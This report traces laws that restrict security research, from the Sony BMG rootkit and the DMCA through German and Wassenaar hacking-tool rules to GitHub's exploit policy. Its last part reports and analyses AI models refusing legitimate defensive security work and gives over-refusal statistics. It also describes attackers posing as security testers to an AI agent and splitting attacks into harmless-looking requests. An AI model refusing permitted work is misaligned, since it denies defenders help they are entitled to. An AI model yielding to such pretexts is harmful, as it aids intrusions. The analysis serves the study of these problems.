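Mulligan and Perzanowski say Russinovich was the first to speak publicly because others feared legal action. They had advised Felten and Halderman on the legal side of their research, so they knew the case well but were hardly neutral. F-Secure may have stayed silent for another reason, since security companies often warn a manufacturer privately and give it time to fix a flaw. Russinovich faced the same law and published anyway. In November, Sony BMG promised not to bring DMCA claims against legitimate research on its copy protection, but researchers couldn't have known in October that it would.

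### The settlements and the rights holders' case

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer law, charged Sony BMG with installing risky software without consent, hiding it and failing to provide a reasonable way to remove it. In a January 2007 settlement, Sony BMG agreed to stop hiding such software, exchange the affected CDs and pay customers up to $150 each for damage suffered while trying to remove the software. The company did not admit breaking the law. According to Kaplan's *Sony BMG settles with FTC*, it had already agreed to pay $4.25 million to settle with 39 states, and it said it had no current plans to release more CDs with copy-limiting software. California received $750,000 in penalties and costs in a separate settlement. According to the state's complaint, about 930,000 affected CDs were sold there, but the California Attorney General's *Attorney General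 Lockyer Announces Settlement with SONY BMG* says the number of buyers whose computers were damaged is unknown.

A digital copy is as good as the original and costs almost nothing to make, and a record company may lose a sale when a buyer copies a disc for a friend. Copy protection on a home computer cannot stop an expert, so publishers want the law to deter people from breaking it and from distributing tools that let everyone else break it. They can also fairly object that a paper on how to defeat copy protection is useful to pirates.

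The Los Angeles Times' *Rootkits Be Gone* (2007) argued that software on the buyer's computer was one of the most effective ways to stop copying without making discs unplayable, but that users would easily find and defeat it unless it was hidden, which was the rootkit's purpose. The newspaper said the FTC had all but guaranteed that people would get around the protection by banning concealment. Halderman and Felten describe the same conflict from the user's side. People secure a computer by knowing and controlling what runs on it, and this kind of DRM works only if it prevents them from doing so.

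Copy protection on CDs did too little good to justify the danger. One unprotected copy on a file-sharing network was enough to supply everyone, and Halderman and Felten observed that every commercially valuable song appeared on these networks by its release. A buyer could keep the XCP copy-protection software from loading by holding down the Shift key or by covering the disc's outer edge with a felt-tip pen. Sony BMG sent customers instructions for making unprotected copies because so many of them wanted the music on their iPods. The rights holders' argument is stronger for films and games, which publishers can encrypt from the start and which take more skill to copy.

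### Exemptions that expire every three years

Section 1201 allows this sort of damage to be corrected through temporary exemptions, which the public can propose every three years. The Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office, advises the Librarian of Congress on which to adopt. The Register recommends an exemption only if "the preponderance of the evidence" shows that the conditions are met. The first review produced two exemptions and the 2024 review more than two dozen, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024).

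Felten and Halderman asked for an exemption in December 2005, while the Sony BMG scandal was still in the news. They wanted to protect researchers, and also customers who disabled dangerous copy protection just to play a CD they had bought. In November 2006, the U.S. Copyright Office (2006) announced six exemptions. One allowed people to break CD copy protection that endangered a computer, but only to test, investigate or correct the security flaw. It came a year after the recall and did not cover flaws in other products. By late 2012, no temporary exemption for security research remained.

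In 2015 the Librarian of Congress adopted a much broader exemption for security research. It let researchers break locks on software in consumer devices, voting machines, cars and certain medical devices if they had acquired the device lawfully, worked in a controlled setting and broke no other law. The exemption took effect immediately for voting machines and a year later for the other devices. The 2018 version dropped the list of devices and added computer systems and networks whose owners had given permission. In 2021 the Librarian removed the condition that the research break no other law, though researchers can still be prosecuted or sued under those other laws. None of these exemptions lifts the separate ban on supplying tools, so a researcher may be free to break a lock but not to give colleagues the program that does it.

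In its 2024 review, the Copyright Office considered an exemption for research on the "trustworthiness" of AI systems, such as tests for bias or for sexually explicit output. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the president on telecommunications policy, supported an AI exemption modelled on the one for security research. The Register recommended against it. Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* reports that she attributed the harms to this research to companies' control of their online platforms, not to section 1201. In IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024), an official stressed that the Office was not judging the merits of the research.

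The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* still welcomed one part of the decision, the Office's statement that common methods of testing AI do not violate section 1201 even without an exemption. But a copyright exemption cannot stop the provider of a hosted model from closing a researcher's account for breaking its terms of use. In January 2026 HackerOne, a company that connects organisations with outside security researchers, published a framework meant to give AI researchers more legal certainty. *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the framework is voluntary. Researchers therefore still depend on each provider's goodwill.

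The next set of exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030. On 28 October 2026, the U.S. Copyright Office announced that the Register intends to recommend renewing every current exemption except the one for repairing medical devices (*Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, 2026). The planned renewals include security research, according to an investor newsletter, *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One* (Gayed, 2026). The medical exemption lets hospitals and independent technicians get past software locks to fix equipment such as scanners. Device makers opposed it, while one repair company warned that without it patients would wait longer for broken machines to be fixed. The Office will consider that exemption afresh with the new proposals. The first comments are due on 7 December 2026 and the last on 22 March 2027.

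### Counting research that never happened

There is good evidence that section 1201 has delayed or suppressed some research. Felten's team withdrew a finished paper. Niels Ferguson announced in 2001 that he had broken a video protection system, but he never published the details. Felten and Halderman described the Sony BMG delay first-hand and named the product and the period, although they did so while asking for an exemption. These cases don't show how often research is delayed or suppressed.

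Surveys provide only limited evidence of the law's effect on security research. In one published by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration in 2016, 60 per cent of security researchers said the threat of legal action might keep them from working with a company to disclose a flaw. The question covered legal threats of every kind, and researchers who avoid the company may still publish the flaw. People who had already left the field because of the law were also unlikely to answer a survey of active researchers.

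Court records are also a poor guide to how much the law deters research. Few lawsuits against researchers could mean that the law is harmless or that nearly everyone is obeying it. The threats that become public are also unusual, because their targets had the nerve and the legal help to resist. Felten had a university behind him and went to court, and SunnComm backed down after an outcry. A student who receives a similar threat may quietly choose another topic, and a lawyer's advice to drop a project normally stays confidential.

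The loss from each abandoned project could be large, because few people do this work. A post about the Sony BMG case on the Shostack + Friends Blog estimated that 500 to 2,000 researchers actively published this sort of analysis, and suggested that the hidden software they had found was only a sample. If one of them gives up on a product, there may be nobody else looking at it, and no one can say what flaw they would have found.

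The staggered start of the 2015 exemption offers a partial test of whether the law had kept researchers from publishing flaws. Researchers could use the exemption immediately for voting machines, but only from October 2016 for cars and medical devices. If published flaws in cars had jumped after that date with no similar jump for voting machines, the law would be a likely reason for the earlier shortage. But carmakers were starting to pay outsiders to report flaws at about the same time, and that alone could have caused an increase.

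## Laws and rules against hacking tools, 2007 to 2022

Section 1201 covers only tools for getting past copyright locks. From 2007, governments also tried to control hacking tools in general. This was harder because many of these tools have both legitimate and malicious uses. A rule meant to stop only attackers has to depend on something besides the code, such as why someone has the program or who is buying it.

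### Germany's section 202c

In August 2007 Germany added section 202c to its criminal code. The original text applied to anyone who prepared to spy on or intercept data by making, obtaining, selling or distributing passwords, other access codes, or computer programs "whose purpose is the commission of such an offence". The penalty was a fine or up to a year in prison.

According to the German Constitutional Court's decision *BVerfG 2 BvR 2233/07* (2009), the government was worried about tools that people could download almost anonymously and use easily, and it thought only a ban on distributing them would work. It was also implementing the Council of Europe's 2001 Convention on Cybercrime, which covers programs designed "primarily" for crime and exempts authorised testing. The German text contained neither safeguard. In its explanatory notes, the government wrote that the law could cover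 a program even if crime was only one of its purposes. It later assured the upper house of parliament that the law did not cover dual-use tools.

Many researchers did not want to rely on that assurance. Stefan Esser, an expert on the programming language PHP, which many websites use, had spent a month publicising its flaws. Just before the law took effect, he removed all the *exploits* (code that takes advantage of a flaw) from the project's website, SecurityFocus' *German anti-hacker law* (2007) reports. Thierry Zoller, an engineer at a German security company, withdrew a Bluetooth hacking tool. The German site for KisMAC, a program that detects wireless networks, closed, according to Make's *The Hacker Tool Law in Effect*.

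The research group Phenoelit gave up its German site, which listed the default passwords of network equipment. Dark Reading's *Hacking Germany's New Computer Crime Law* reports that the content went to an American site operator. An article reposted by the blogger therealcobracommander (2008) says it went to the Netherlands, where KisMAC's developers also planned to reopen. A German attacker could still download the list from either country, but a law-abiding administrator had more reason to hesitate because the law also covered obtaining such material.

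Some foreigners were wary too. In *New German Hacking Law*, Schneier quotes HD Moore, who created Metasploit, a widely used collection of exploits, as saying he was staying out of Germany. According to the law firm Feil Rechtsanwälte's *Hacker-Paragraph* (2007), the magazine TecChannel filed a criminal complaint in September 2007 against the government's own information security agency for promoting the password cracker John the Ripper. Administrators use such programs to find weak passwords.

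### How the Constitutional Court read the law

Three people challenged the law in the Constitutional Court. One ran a company that did *penetration tests*, which are authorised attempts to break into a client's network to find its weak points. The company got some of its programs from anonymous hacker forums. The second was a Berlin professor who gave students security tools such as nmap, which gathers information about other computers on a network. The professor knew that a few students had misused the tools. The third was a Linux user who feared that merely installing nmap was a crime.

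In May 2009 the court declined to hear the complaints because the law did not apply to anything the three had described, but its reasons gave them most of what they wanted. A program falls under section 202c only if someone developed or altered it intending to use it for these crimes. That intention must also be visible from the outside, for instance in the program's design or in advertising aimed at illegal use. A program that is suitable for crime, or even especially suitable, does not meet this test on that basis alone, so Nmap was legal.

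Some of the forum programs probably met this criterion. But the company's clients had agreed to the security tests, so its staff were not preparing a crime and could obtain even malware to run them. The court suggested keeping records of each client's consent.

Passing malware on was still risky, because people break the law if they expect some recipients to use it illegally and accept that outcome, even if their own aims are lawful. The Justice Ministry thought courts would probably infer that someone who posts malware openly on the internet had accepted that it would be used illegally. A researcher who publishes an exploit to prove that a flaw exists can argue that it was never meant for crime, but may have to convince a judge.

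Parliament's legal affairs committee had already given a similar interpretation before the law passed. Much of the loss of protection therefore came from wording that scared people away from work legislators had not meant to ban, and the court took 21 months to confirm this. Security companies and universities remained uncertain even after the court's decision, according to a parliamentary inquiry text in the archive of the Bundestag (2013). Researchers at Ruhr University Bochum argue in HGI's *Whitepaper "White Hat Hacking in Research" Now Available* that people who find and report a flaw can still face prosecution, partly because of the separate ban on unauthorised access.

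There is little sign that the law hindered criminals. Mark Rasch, an American lawyer writing in The Register (2009), said it had not reduced the spread of hacking tools in Germany or anywhere else. The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, told the court that criminals could still get malware from foreign sources. Both were critics of the law, but their point is hard to dispute because some of the withdrawn tools were moving to other countries.

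### Spyware and the export control of 2013

During the Arab Spring, the uprisings that began in late 2010, it became clear that repressive governments were using Western software to spy on dissidents. Hinck (2018), in *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*, describes products that let governments intercept email and instant messages and watch people through their webcams. Two of the best known were Gamma International's FinFisher and Hacking Team's Remote Control System. Eurasia Review's *Exporting Surveillance* cites reports that Ethiopia's government used European products to spy on people living in the United States and Britain. A ban on criminal hacking tools does little to stop such sales, because the buyers are governments, which can make their own spying legal.

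Britain and France took the problem to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 41 countries that agrees on which weapons and dual-use goods its members should control. In December 2013 the group added "intrusion software" to its list. Its decisions are not legally binding, so each country has to put them into its own law and decides which exports to license. The campaign group Privacy International cautiously welcomed the change in a statement that IFEX published.

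To count as intrusion software, a program had to meet two conditions. First, someone must have specially designed or modified it to escape monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat a computer's protective measures. Second, it had to do at least one of the following:

- take data from the computer, or change data on it
- alter the normal course of another program so that it runs instructions from outside.

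The control applied to the systems and programs for creating, delivering, operating or communicating with intrusion software, and to the "technology", including technical know-how, for developing it. It did not apply to intrusion software itself. Bratus, Capelis and colleagues (2014), in *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of Intrusion Software and Controlled Items*, understood this exclusion as an attempt to let researchers keep exchanging malware samples.

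The attempt failed because researchers share more than samples. A useful report of a flaw often explains how to exploit it, and this explanation could count as technology for developing intrusion software. So could a *proof of concept*, an exploit written to show that a flaw is real. The controls also covered programs that researchers write to generate exploits automatically, which help them tell which of many flaws need fixing first. They covered many penetration testing products too, because these deliver an exploit and then control the target computer, just as spyware does. The computer's owner has agreed to the test, but the definition did not mention consent.

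Bratus and colleagues argued that the definition of intrusion software even covered Detours, a Microsoft library that programmers use to monitor and patch running software, because it changes the normal course of a program. That reading seems too broad, since the definition also required software to be designed to escape monitoring or defeat protection. Their argument was stronger for exploits and testing tools.

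They proposed controlling software that secretly sends data out of a computer, since a government cannot spy on someone without receiving the data. Their definition exempted software that had informed permission from a user or administrator. The definition would have covered the main function of products like FinFisher without restricting research on exploits. It would also have missed companies that sell governments only the exploit and let them write the rest of the spyware.

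### The American draft of 2015

In May 2015 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which handles export licences, published a draft rule to carry out the Wassenaar decision. *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015) would control items including penetration-testing products and unpublished research on how to exploit flaws. Companies would need a licence to send these items to any country except Canada, with almost no exceptions. The government could ask to see their source code. It would normally refuse a licence for anything that contained or supported a rootkit or a *zero-day* exploit (one for a flaw that has no fix yet).

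According to Hinck, even giving an exploit to a foreign citizen might have required a licence. A security company with staff in several countries would have needed permission to discuss some of its work internally. The Bureau promised to look favourably on applications from US companies' foreign subsidiaries in most countries. It expected to issue broad licences and estimated that each application form would take 58 minutes to complete.

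The government asked the public whether the draft rule would harm legitimate research or companies' ability to protect their networks, and received nearly 300 comments in two months. According to the summary in the Federal Register's *Rules and Regulations* (2021), many commenters argued that the controls were too broad and did not accurately describe their intended targets. Many also objected to the number of licences needed for ordinary security work, and said that the control on technology could cripple research. The critics included companies that sold security products, such as Symantec and FireEye, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a non-profit. The government withdrew the draft.

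Other countries' rules were already in force. That autumn, HP pulled out of Mobile Pwn2Own, a contest in Tokyo where researchers demonstrate new attacks on phones. HP had planned to buy the flaws and pass the details to the phones' manufacturers immediately. This meant sending exploits across borders during the event, and HP manager Jewel Timpe told Threatpost that the company could not find a quick way to get the licences. In a mailing-list post, the contest's organiser, Dragos Ruiu, called it the "first bona fide research casualty" of the new wording (Ruiu, 2015, *PacSec (Tokyo Nov 11-12)*). He said HP had spent a million dollars on legal advice, a figure the company did not confirm.

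HP blamed Japan's version of the control, not the American draft, and planned to return to the sister contest in Vancouver the following spring. Timpe and Ruiu both found Canada's version much clearer. So the same international text could be workable in one country and stop a company from taking part in a contest in another. The Tokyo contest was due to go ahead without HP, and Ruiu was looking for new sponsors, so the withdrawal may have delayed or prevented fewer repairs than first seemed likely.

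### The exemptions of 2017 and the rule of 2021

The United States asked the other Wassenaar members to narrow the control. They refused in December 2016 but agreed a year later. One change limited the control on software to programs that create or deliver intrusion software or are designed for its "command and control". Another exempted software that only provides updates authorised by the system's owner or operator. The most important change for researchers exempted technology exchanged to disclose a flaw or respond to an incident. Virus Bulletin's *Vulnerability disclosure and botnet takedown not to be hindered by Wassenaar Arrangement* (2017) welcomed the changes because the old wording had threatened both such disclosures and the sharing of tools that criminals use to run networks of hijacked computers.

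The exemption for disclosure and incident response covered technology but not finished tools. A researcher could explain a flaw to a foreign manufacturer without a licence, but a company selling penetration-testing software abroad might still need one. Hinck also pointed out that the basic definition of intrusion software remained broad.

The United States published its new rule in October 2021. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2022), it took effect on 7 March 2022, more than eight years after the original Wassenaar decision. The Commerce Department wanted to ensure that American companies were "not fueling authoritarian practices", as the law firm Wiley reports in *Commerce Department Issues Long-Awaited Rule on Cybersecurity, Hacking Tools* (2021).

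The new rule kept the list of controlled items but added an exception that let companies export them to most countries without a licence, depending mainly on the buyer. The exception did not cover sales to governments in a long list of countries. In a shorter list of higher-risk countries, it also excluded most private buyers. It did not apply to any buyer if the seller knew, or had reason to know, that someone would use the item on a computer system without its owner's permission. The rule did not cover anything already published.

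The stricter treatment of governments fits the abuse that had prompted the control, but it also restricted government defenders. In most of the listed countries, a government's incident-response team could not get the controlled tools under the exception, though it could still receive technical information about a flaw or an attack.

Sellers had to work out which category each customer belonged to. The law firm DLA Piper thought, in *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021), that the exception depended so heavily on the facts of each sale that it would help with only a narrow range of exports. The Commerce Department expected the rule to have minimal impact. A large company can pay lawyers to check its customers, but a two-person company may turn away a foreign customer to avoid the work.

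### GitHub and the Exchange exploit

Private companies also decide which hacking tools people can share. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, is a website where programmers store and publish code. In March 2021 the researcher Nguyen Jang posted a proof of concept there for flaws in Exchange, Microsoft's email server software. GitHub removed it within hours, Vice reported.

Microsoft had released fixes the week before, but many organisations had not installed them. Packet Storm's *Critics Fume After Github Removes Exploit Code For Exchange Vulnerabilities* repeats estimates that attackers had already infected as many as 100,000 servers and that at least ten advanced hacking groups were using the flaws. GitHub accepted that such code has educational and research value, but said it had removed the code because attackers were exploiting the flaws at the time.

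Researchers disagreed about the removal. In CyberScoop's *GitHub removes researcher's Exchange Server exploit, sparking industry debate*, the security expert Katie Moussouris argued that published exploits can push organisations to install fixes. Other analysts replied that small organisations may lack the staff to do so quickly. Matt Graeber of the security company Red Canary wanted researchers to keep their exploits private and publish advice on defence. The security company Tenable complained in *GitHub's Role in, and Responsibility to, the Security Community* that the removal kept defenders from analysing the code while attacks continued.

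Tenable's complaint is only partly convincing, because the code was still available on GitLab, a competing site, according to Vumetric's *Microsoft's GitHub under fire after disappearing proof-of-concept exploit* (2021). Both defenders and attackers could get it there if they knew where to look. The advanced groups already had working exploits, so the removal could hinder only less skilled attackers, and probably not for long. GitHub's ownership made the removal worse, because GitHub had taken down evidence of a flaw in its parent company's product.

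In late April GitHub published a draft policy and invited comments. The final version, announced in *Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research* (2021), replaced broad wording that people could have read as hostile to dual-use projects. It explicitly allows research on exploits and malware, and gives users a way to appeal. GitHub may still restrict such code in rare cases of very widespread abuse, when attackers are using GitHub itself to deliver it. In most of these cases GitHub requires people to log in to see the code. It removes the code only as a last resort, and lifts restrictions afterwards where feasible.

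The reason GitHub gave in March would probably not be enough under this policy. Attackers were exploiting the Exchange flaws, but GitHub did not say they were downloading Jang's code from its site to do so.

### Tool, purpose, buyer or moment of attack

| Rule | What it depended on | What defenders could do | What remained difficult |
|---|---|---|---|
| US draft, 2015 | What the tool could do | Share controlled items with Canada | Nearly all other cross-border sharing |
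| Section 202c, after 2009 | The developer's purpose and the user's intent | Use dual-use tools, and obtain malware for authorised tests | Posting malware openly |
| US rule, in force from 2022 | The buyer, the country and the known use | Export to most countries, and publish openly | Checking each customer |
| GitHub's policy, from June 2021 | Whether attackers were using GitHub in an ongoing attack | Publish exploits and malware for research | Possible limits during a widespread attack |

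The draft that restricted tools according to what they could do was the worst for defenders, because their tools do the same things as attackers' tools. GitHub's policy interfered with defenders least, because it applies to particular copies of code during an attack and leaves other research on the site alone. A website can be this precise only because it can see how people use what it hosts, whereas a government that licenses exports has to decide before the buyer has done anything.

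Germany's purpose-based law also protected most defenders once the court had interpreted it, though they had to trust prosecutors to agree about their purpose. The German and American rules treat publication in opposite ways. In Germany, posting malware openly is the riskiest thing a researcher can do with it, because anyone might download it. Under the American rule, a published program needs no licence, but sending the same program privately to a foreign customer may require one.

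The buyer-based rule best suits the original problem. FinFisher was openly a tool for police and intelligence agencies, so a licensing official would have learned little from a test of criminal purpose and needed to know which government was buying it.

The early evidence that export controls slowed the spyware trade is weak. The European Union had intrusion software on its control list from 2015, yet Hinck wrote in January 2018 that there were still new revelations of European companies selling surveillance tools to Middle Eastern dictators. Some of those companies may have had licences, since each government decided whether to grant them. Israel is not a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement, but its law automatically adopts the Wassenaar list. It considered a stricter definition in early 2016, then substantially loosened its licensing requirements a few months later. The American rule came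 later still, and the companies behind FinFisher and Remote Control System were European. The controls may still have prevented some sales, but measuring that effect would require records of refused licences and abandoned deals, which governments and spyware companies have little reason to publish.

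## Language models that refuse defensive work, 2023 to 2026

An export official can ask who is buying a program and why, but the provider of an AI model usually has only the text of a conversation. Software has to decide within seconds whether to help, and some of its decisions will inevitably be wrong. Refusing a legitimate request is called *over-refusal*, and researchers have published tests for it since 2023.

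### How a model comes to refuse

Developers usually write a detailed policy on what the model may help with, then train the model to follow it using examples written by people or other models, according to Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) describes two main stages of training. The company first trained the model on responses that reason about the refusal policy. It then used reinforcement learning, which strengthens the responses that score best, on both harmful and harmless requests. The second stage was meant to teach the model which requests to refuse.

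A model trained this way generalises from its examples, sometimes to harmless requests that nobody had in mind. The training does not produce a list of forbidden requests that someone could read and correct.

A provider can adjust how strict its classifiers are. Anthropic runs classifiers on all traffic to its model Claude Sonnet 5, and by default they block exploit development but allow searches for vulnerabilities. For the more capable Fable 5, Anthropic set a wide "safety margin", so a request had to look very clearly safe to get through. The company classes log analysis, incident response and taking malware apart as benign, but accepts that the margin will block some of this work. Anthropic wrote that it chose a wider margin for the next version because that model was better at hacking.

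Trained refusals can matter more than filters. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 per cent of a set of advanced requests, such as building exploits and getting past login checks, with its usual filters and 2.0 per cent without them. A version that OpenAI had retrained to refuse less completed 95.0 per cent. OpenAI designed the test around requests the retrained model was meant to accept, so filters may account for more of the refusals in everyday defensive work. Even so, trained refusals are harder to remove, because someone has to retrain the model, whereas a provider can switch off a filter for one customer.

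### Why a defender's question looks like an attacker's

An incident responder may ask how a piece of malware survives a restart so they can remove it, and a criminal may ask the same question to copy the method.

Sorting requests by attack technique doesn't solve the problem, because requests in the same category can differ in risk. Linder and colleagues compared two requests that a standard catalogue of attack techniques puts in the same category. One was about how to run a script whenever someone logs into Windows, and the other was about how to load software whenever a certain Cisco network device starts. The security experts who rated them considered the Windows request low-risk and quite common among legitimate users, since administrators do this routinely. They rated the Cisco request as riskier, less common and much harder to carry out without help.

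Linder and colleagues suggest rating a request by how much of an attack the answer would complete, how much harm the attack could do and how much expertise it needs. A developer would weigh these ratings against the benefit to defenders and how often legitimate users ask for the same thing. The ratings depend on expert judgement, and experts sometimes disagree. The researchers have not yet built a system that assigns the ratings automatically.

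Early tests of over-refusal used invented prompts. XSTest contains harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, as a question about killing a frozen program resembles one about killing a person. OR-Bench also tests for over-refusal, and CyberSecEval 2 includes a measure of false refusals in cybersecurity. In *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), two methods of protecting a model caused it to refuse less than 1 per cent of ordinary reasoning, maths and coding questions, but raised its refusals on XSTest by 8 and 16 percentage points. A low refusal rate on ordinary questions is therefore weak evidence that a model will answer harmless questions that sound dangerous.

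### The student competition study

The most detailed evidence on defenders comes from the student competition study, which Campbell and colleagues at the AI data company Scale AI published in March 2026. A program searched the 2,390 prompts for attack vocabulary, claims of authorisation and words that indicated the task, and searched the responses for typical refusal phrases.

| Prompts | Share refused |
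|---|---|
| All prompts | 12.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 6.6% |
| With attack vocabulary | 30.5% |
| Without attack vocabulary | 11.2% |
| With a claim of authorisation | 21.8% |
| Without a claim of authorisation | 11.6% |
| System hardening | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
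| Log analysis | 0% |

The total of 291 refusals suggests that each prompt went to only one model, so some of the difference between the models may come from the prompts they received.

The attack vocabulary consisted of eleven words, including "exploit", "payload" and "shell". Models were 2.72 times as likely to refuse prompts that contained one. This fits the absence of refusals in log analysis, which needs few such words, but it does not explain the refusals in system hardening. Hardening means tightening a computer's settings and turning off services it doesn't need, and people can usually ask for help with it without mentioning attacks.

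To look for other causes, the researchers turned each prompt into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They then trained a program to predict refusals from the embeddings. They scored it by AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen refused prompt above a randomly chosen answered one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. Predictions from the embeddings alone scored 0.827, while predictions from attack vocabulary and claims of authorisation together scored 0.572.

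Refused prompts also tended to resemble each other. On average, the models refused 32.7 per cent of the ten prompts most similar to a refused one, compared with about 12 per cent of prompts overall. The researchers concluded that the models react to a prompt's general similarity to harmful material rather than to particular words.

The counts support the second point. The published percentages imply that about 118 prompts contained an attack word and that the models refused 36 of these. The other 255 refusals, nearly nine in ten, involved none of the eleven words. Even if the models had used a blocklist, removing a few words from it would have prevented few of the refusals. In his plain-language summary, Campbell nevertheless calls vocabulary the strongest signal in the data.

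The embedding result is less informative about what caused the refusals, because an embedding reflects a prompt's topic, wording and purpose together. It can predict refusals without showing which of these mattered. Clusters of similar refused prompts would also appear if students sent the same question several times in slightly different words.

### How reliable the figures are

The study's biggest technical problem is how it counts refusals. The program marked a response as a refusal if it contained any phrase on a list that included "potentially malicious" and "could be used for". A helpful answer that mentioned blocking potentially malicious traffic would therefore count as a refusal. Such phrases are especially likely in answers about malware and hardening, the two tasks with the highest refusal rates.

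Three of the researchers checked 200 responses by hand. They marked 35 per cent as refusals, while the program had marked 50 per cent. The researchers and the program agreed on 80 per cent of the responses, so the researchers must have confirmed 65 of the 100 refusals the program had marked and found 5 that it had missed.

Campbell and colleagues infer that their published rates are upper limits, but the overall rate may not be one. They call the sample random, yet half of it consisted of marked refusals, compared with 12.2 per cent of the full data. In the sample, 65 per cent of the marked refusals were real, and 5 per cent of the unmarked responses were refusals that the program had missed. If the same rates apply to the full data, the refusals it caught make up about 7.9 per cent of responses and those it missed about 4.4 per cent. The total of 12.3 per cent is almost exactly the published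 rate. The sample contained only five missed refusals, too few for a precise estimate, but the overall figure could be roughly right even though many individual labels are wrong. The comparisons between tasks are less secure, because the errors may be concentrated in some of them.

Phrase matching can be more accurate than this. In *RefusalBench* (2026), which tests refusals of biology prompts, a similar program agreed with a panel of three judges on 97.3 per cent of 150 responses.

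The main vocabulary comparison has a different weakness. The researchers describe the prompts with and without attack words as "semantically equivalent", but they only compared one whole group with the other. A student who writes "payload" is probably making a different, and possibly riskier, request than a student who needs a firewall rule. To isolate the effect of a word, the researchers would have had to send the same request with and without it. They announce such an experiment in an appendix, but the instructions and example there are for removing claims of authorisation.

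Some of the requests were also less clearly defensive than the researchers suggest. In their example, someone asked for a program to try default passwords on every web application on a network, for a competition try-out. The purpose was legitimate, but the program was an attack tool, so it is debatable whether refusing was a mistake.

Vague answers were probably not counted as refusals. The researchers' definition of a refusal includes them, but the phrases on the list would rarely appear in one. Campbell's summary describes the 12.2 per cent as outright refusals only.

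The study is good evidence that models refused legitimate users. Its main limitation is that it doesn't measure how much security the students lost as a result. The researchers say they compared each team's refusal rate with its competition score, but they don't report the result. A refused student might have reworded the question and lost a few seconds, or might have given up while an attacker was still inside the network.

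### Claims of authorisation that nobody can check

Models refused prompts containing a statement such as "I'm on the blue team" (the usual name for the defending side) nearly twice as often as other prompts. The researchers had expected such statements to make refusals less likely. When the researchers had these prompts rewritten without the statements, the refusal rate fell from 21.8 to 13.7 per cent.

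This is better evidence than the vocabulary comparison because the tasks stayed roughly the same. But only about 130 prompts contained a signal, so the fall amounts to roughly ten refusals. The researchers do not report resending the original prompts unchanged. A model's answers can vary between attempts, so some refused requests might have succeeded the second time anyway.

The list of signals was loose, too, and included "our network" and "defender", which is also the name of Microsoft's antivirus program. The study's highest refusal rate, 50 per cent, was for prompts with both an attack word and a claim of authorisation, but there were only about ten of these prompts.

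If the effect is real, the models were more likely to refuse students who truthfully said their work was defensive than students who gave no explanation. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned to associate such claims with *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, because attackers often pretend to be security researchers.

There is some logic to this suspicion. A claim of authorisation is reassuring only if defenders make it more often than attackers do. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a user is an attacker after making the claim are

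odds before the claim × P(claim | attacker) / P(claim | defender).

Only about 5 or 6 per cent of the students' prompts contained a claim, even loosely defined. If 30 per cent of attackers' prompts contained one, a figure chosen for illustration, the presence of a claim would multiply the odds that a prompt came from an attacker by about five. If models became more helpful whenever they saw the claim, attackers would soon add it to every prompt, since doing so takes no effort.

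Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026) point out in *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* that the attackers in a cyber-espionage campaign Anthropic disclosed in 2025 easily passed off their work to the AI agent as legitimate security testing. They also describe a coding agent that refused to test a Wikipedia login page for someone who claimed to be a Wikipedia security engineer. They think the refusal was right because the agent could not check the claim, but they warn that refusing all such work would make these tools useless to real security engineers.

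Treating the claim as a warning sign does little to stop attackers, who can leave it out. A model that can't verify the claim would do better to give it no weight and judge the requested action. Linder and colleagues recommend something close to this, after finding that three leading models refused one request and accepted another that differed only in its introduction. In both, the user wanted to download files, probably containing passwords, from a company's cloud storage and then erase the activity logs.

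Linder and colleagues acknowledge that when a model judges each action separately, an attacker can divide an attack into small requests that all look harmless. This approach also requires the model to understand what it is acting on. Jones and colleagues found that models relied on superficial signs of whether a target was real. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every task in a set involving harmless dummy servers, but none in a set with realistic pages placed within real organisations' websites. Models examined the target first and then refused in only 18 of 800 attempts at the realistic set.

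A provider could instead check a user's identity outside the conversation, where a false claim is harder to make.

### Refusals by newer models

In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) tested much newer models than the 2024 ones in the competition study. They ran two public exercises three times each. In the first, an AI agent answered 31 questions about a defaced website and a ransomware infection by searching a fictional company's logs. The second was a set of 39 hacking puzzles in an isolated environment.

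| Model | Refusals in log investigation (of 93) | Refusals in hacking puzzles (of 117) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 5 | 117 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 106 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 | 39 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0 | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2 | 5 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 0 | 0 |

The newer models rarely refused to investigate an attack in the logs, which is encouraging for incident responders. But the 2024 models had not refused log analysis either, so this result does not show that models now refuse malware analysis or hardening less often. Many legitimate users, including students and penetration testers, practise on puzzles like those in the second exercise, and two of the most capable models were almost useless to them under the conditions tested.

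Campbell and colleagues had worried that refusals would harm autonomous agents more than people, because an agent might fail silently where a person would rephrase the question. In the log exercise, an agent could still earn points after a refusal if a later attempt succeeded. Fable 5 earned 88.4 per cent of the points despite its five refusals.
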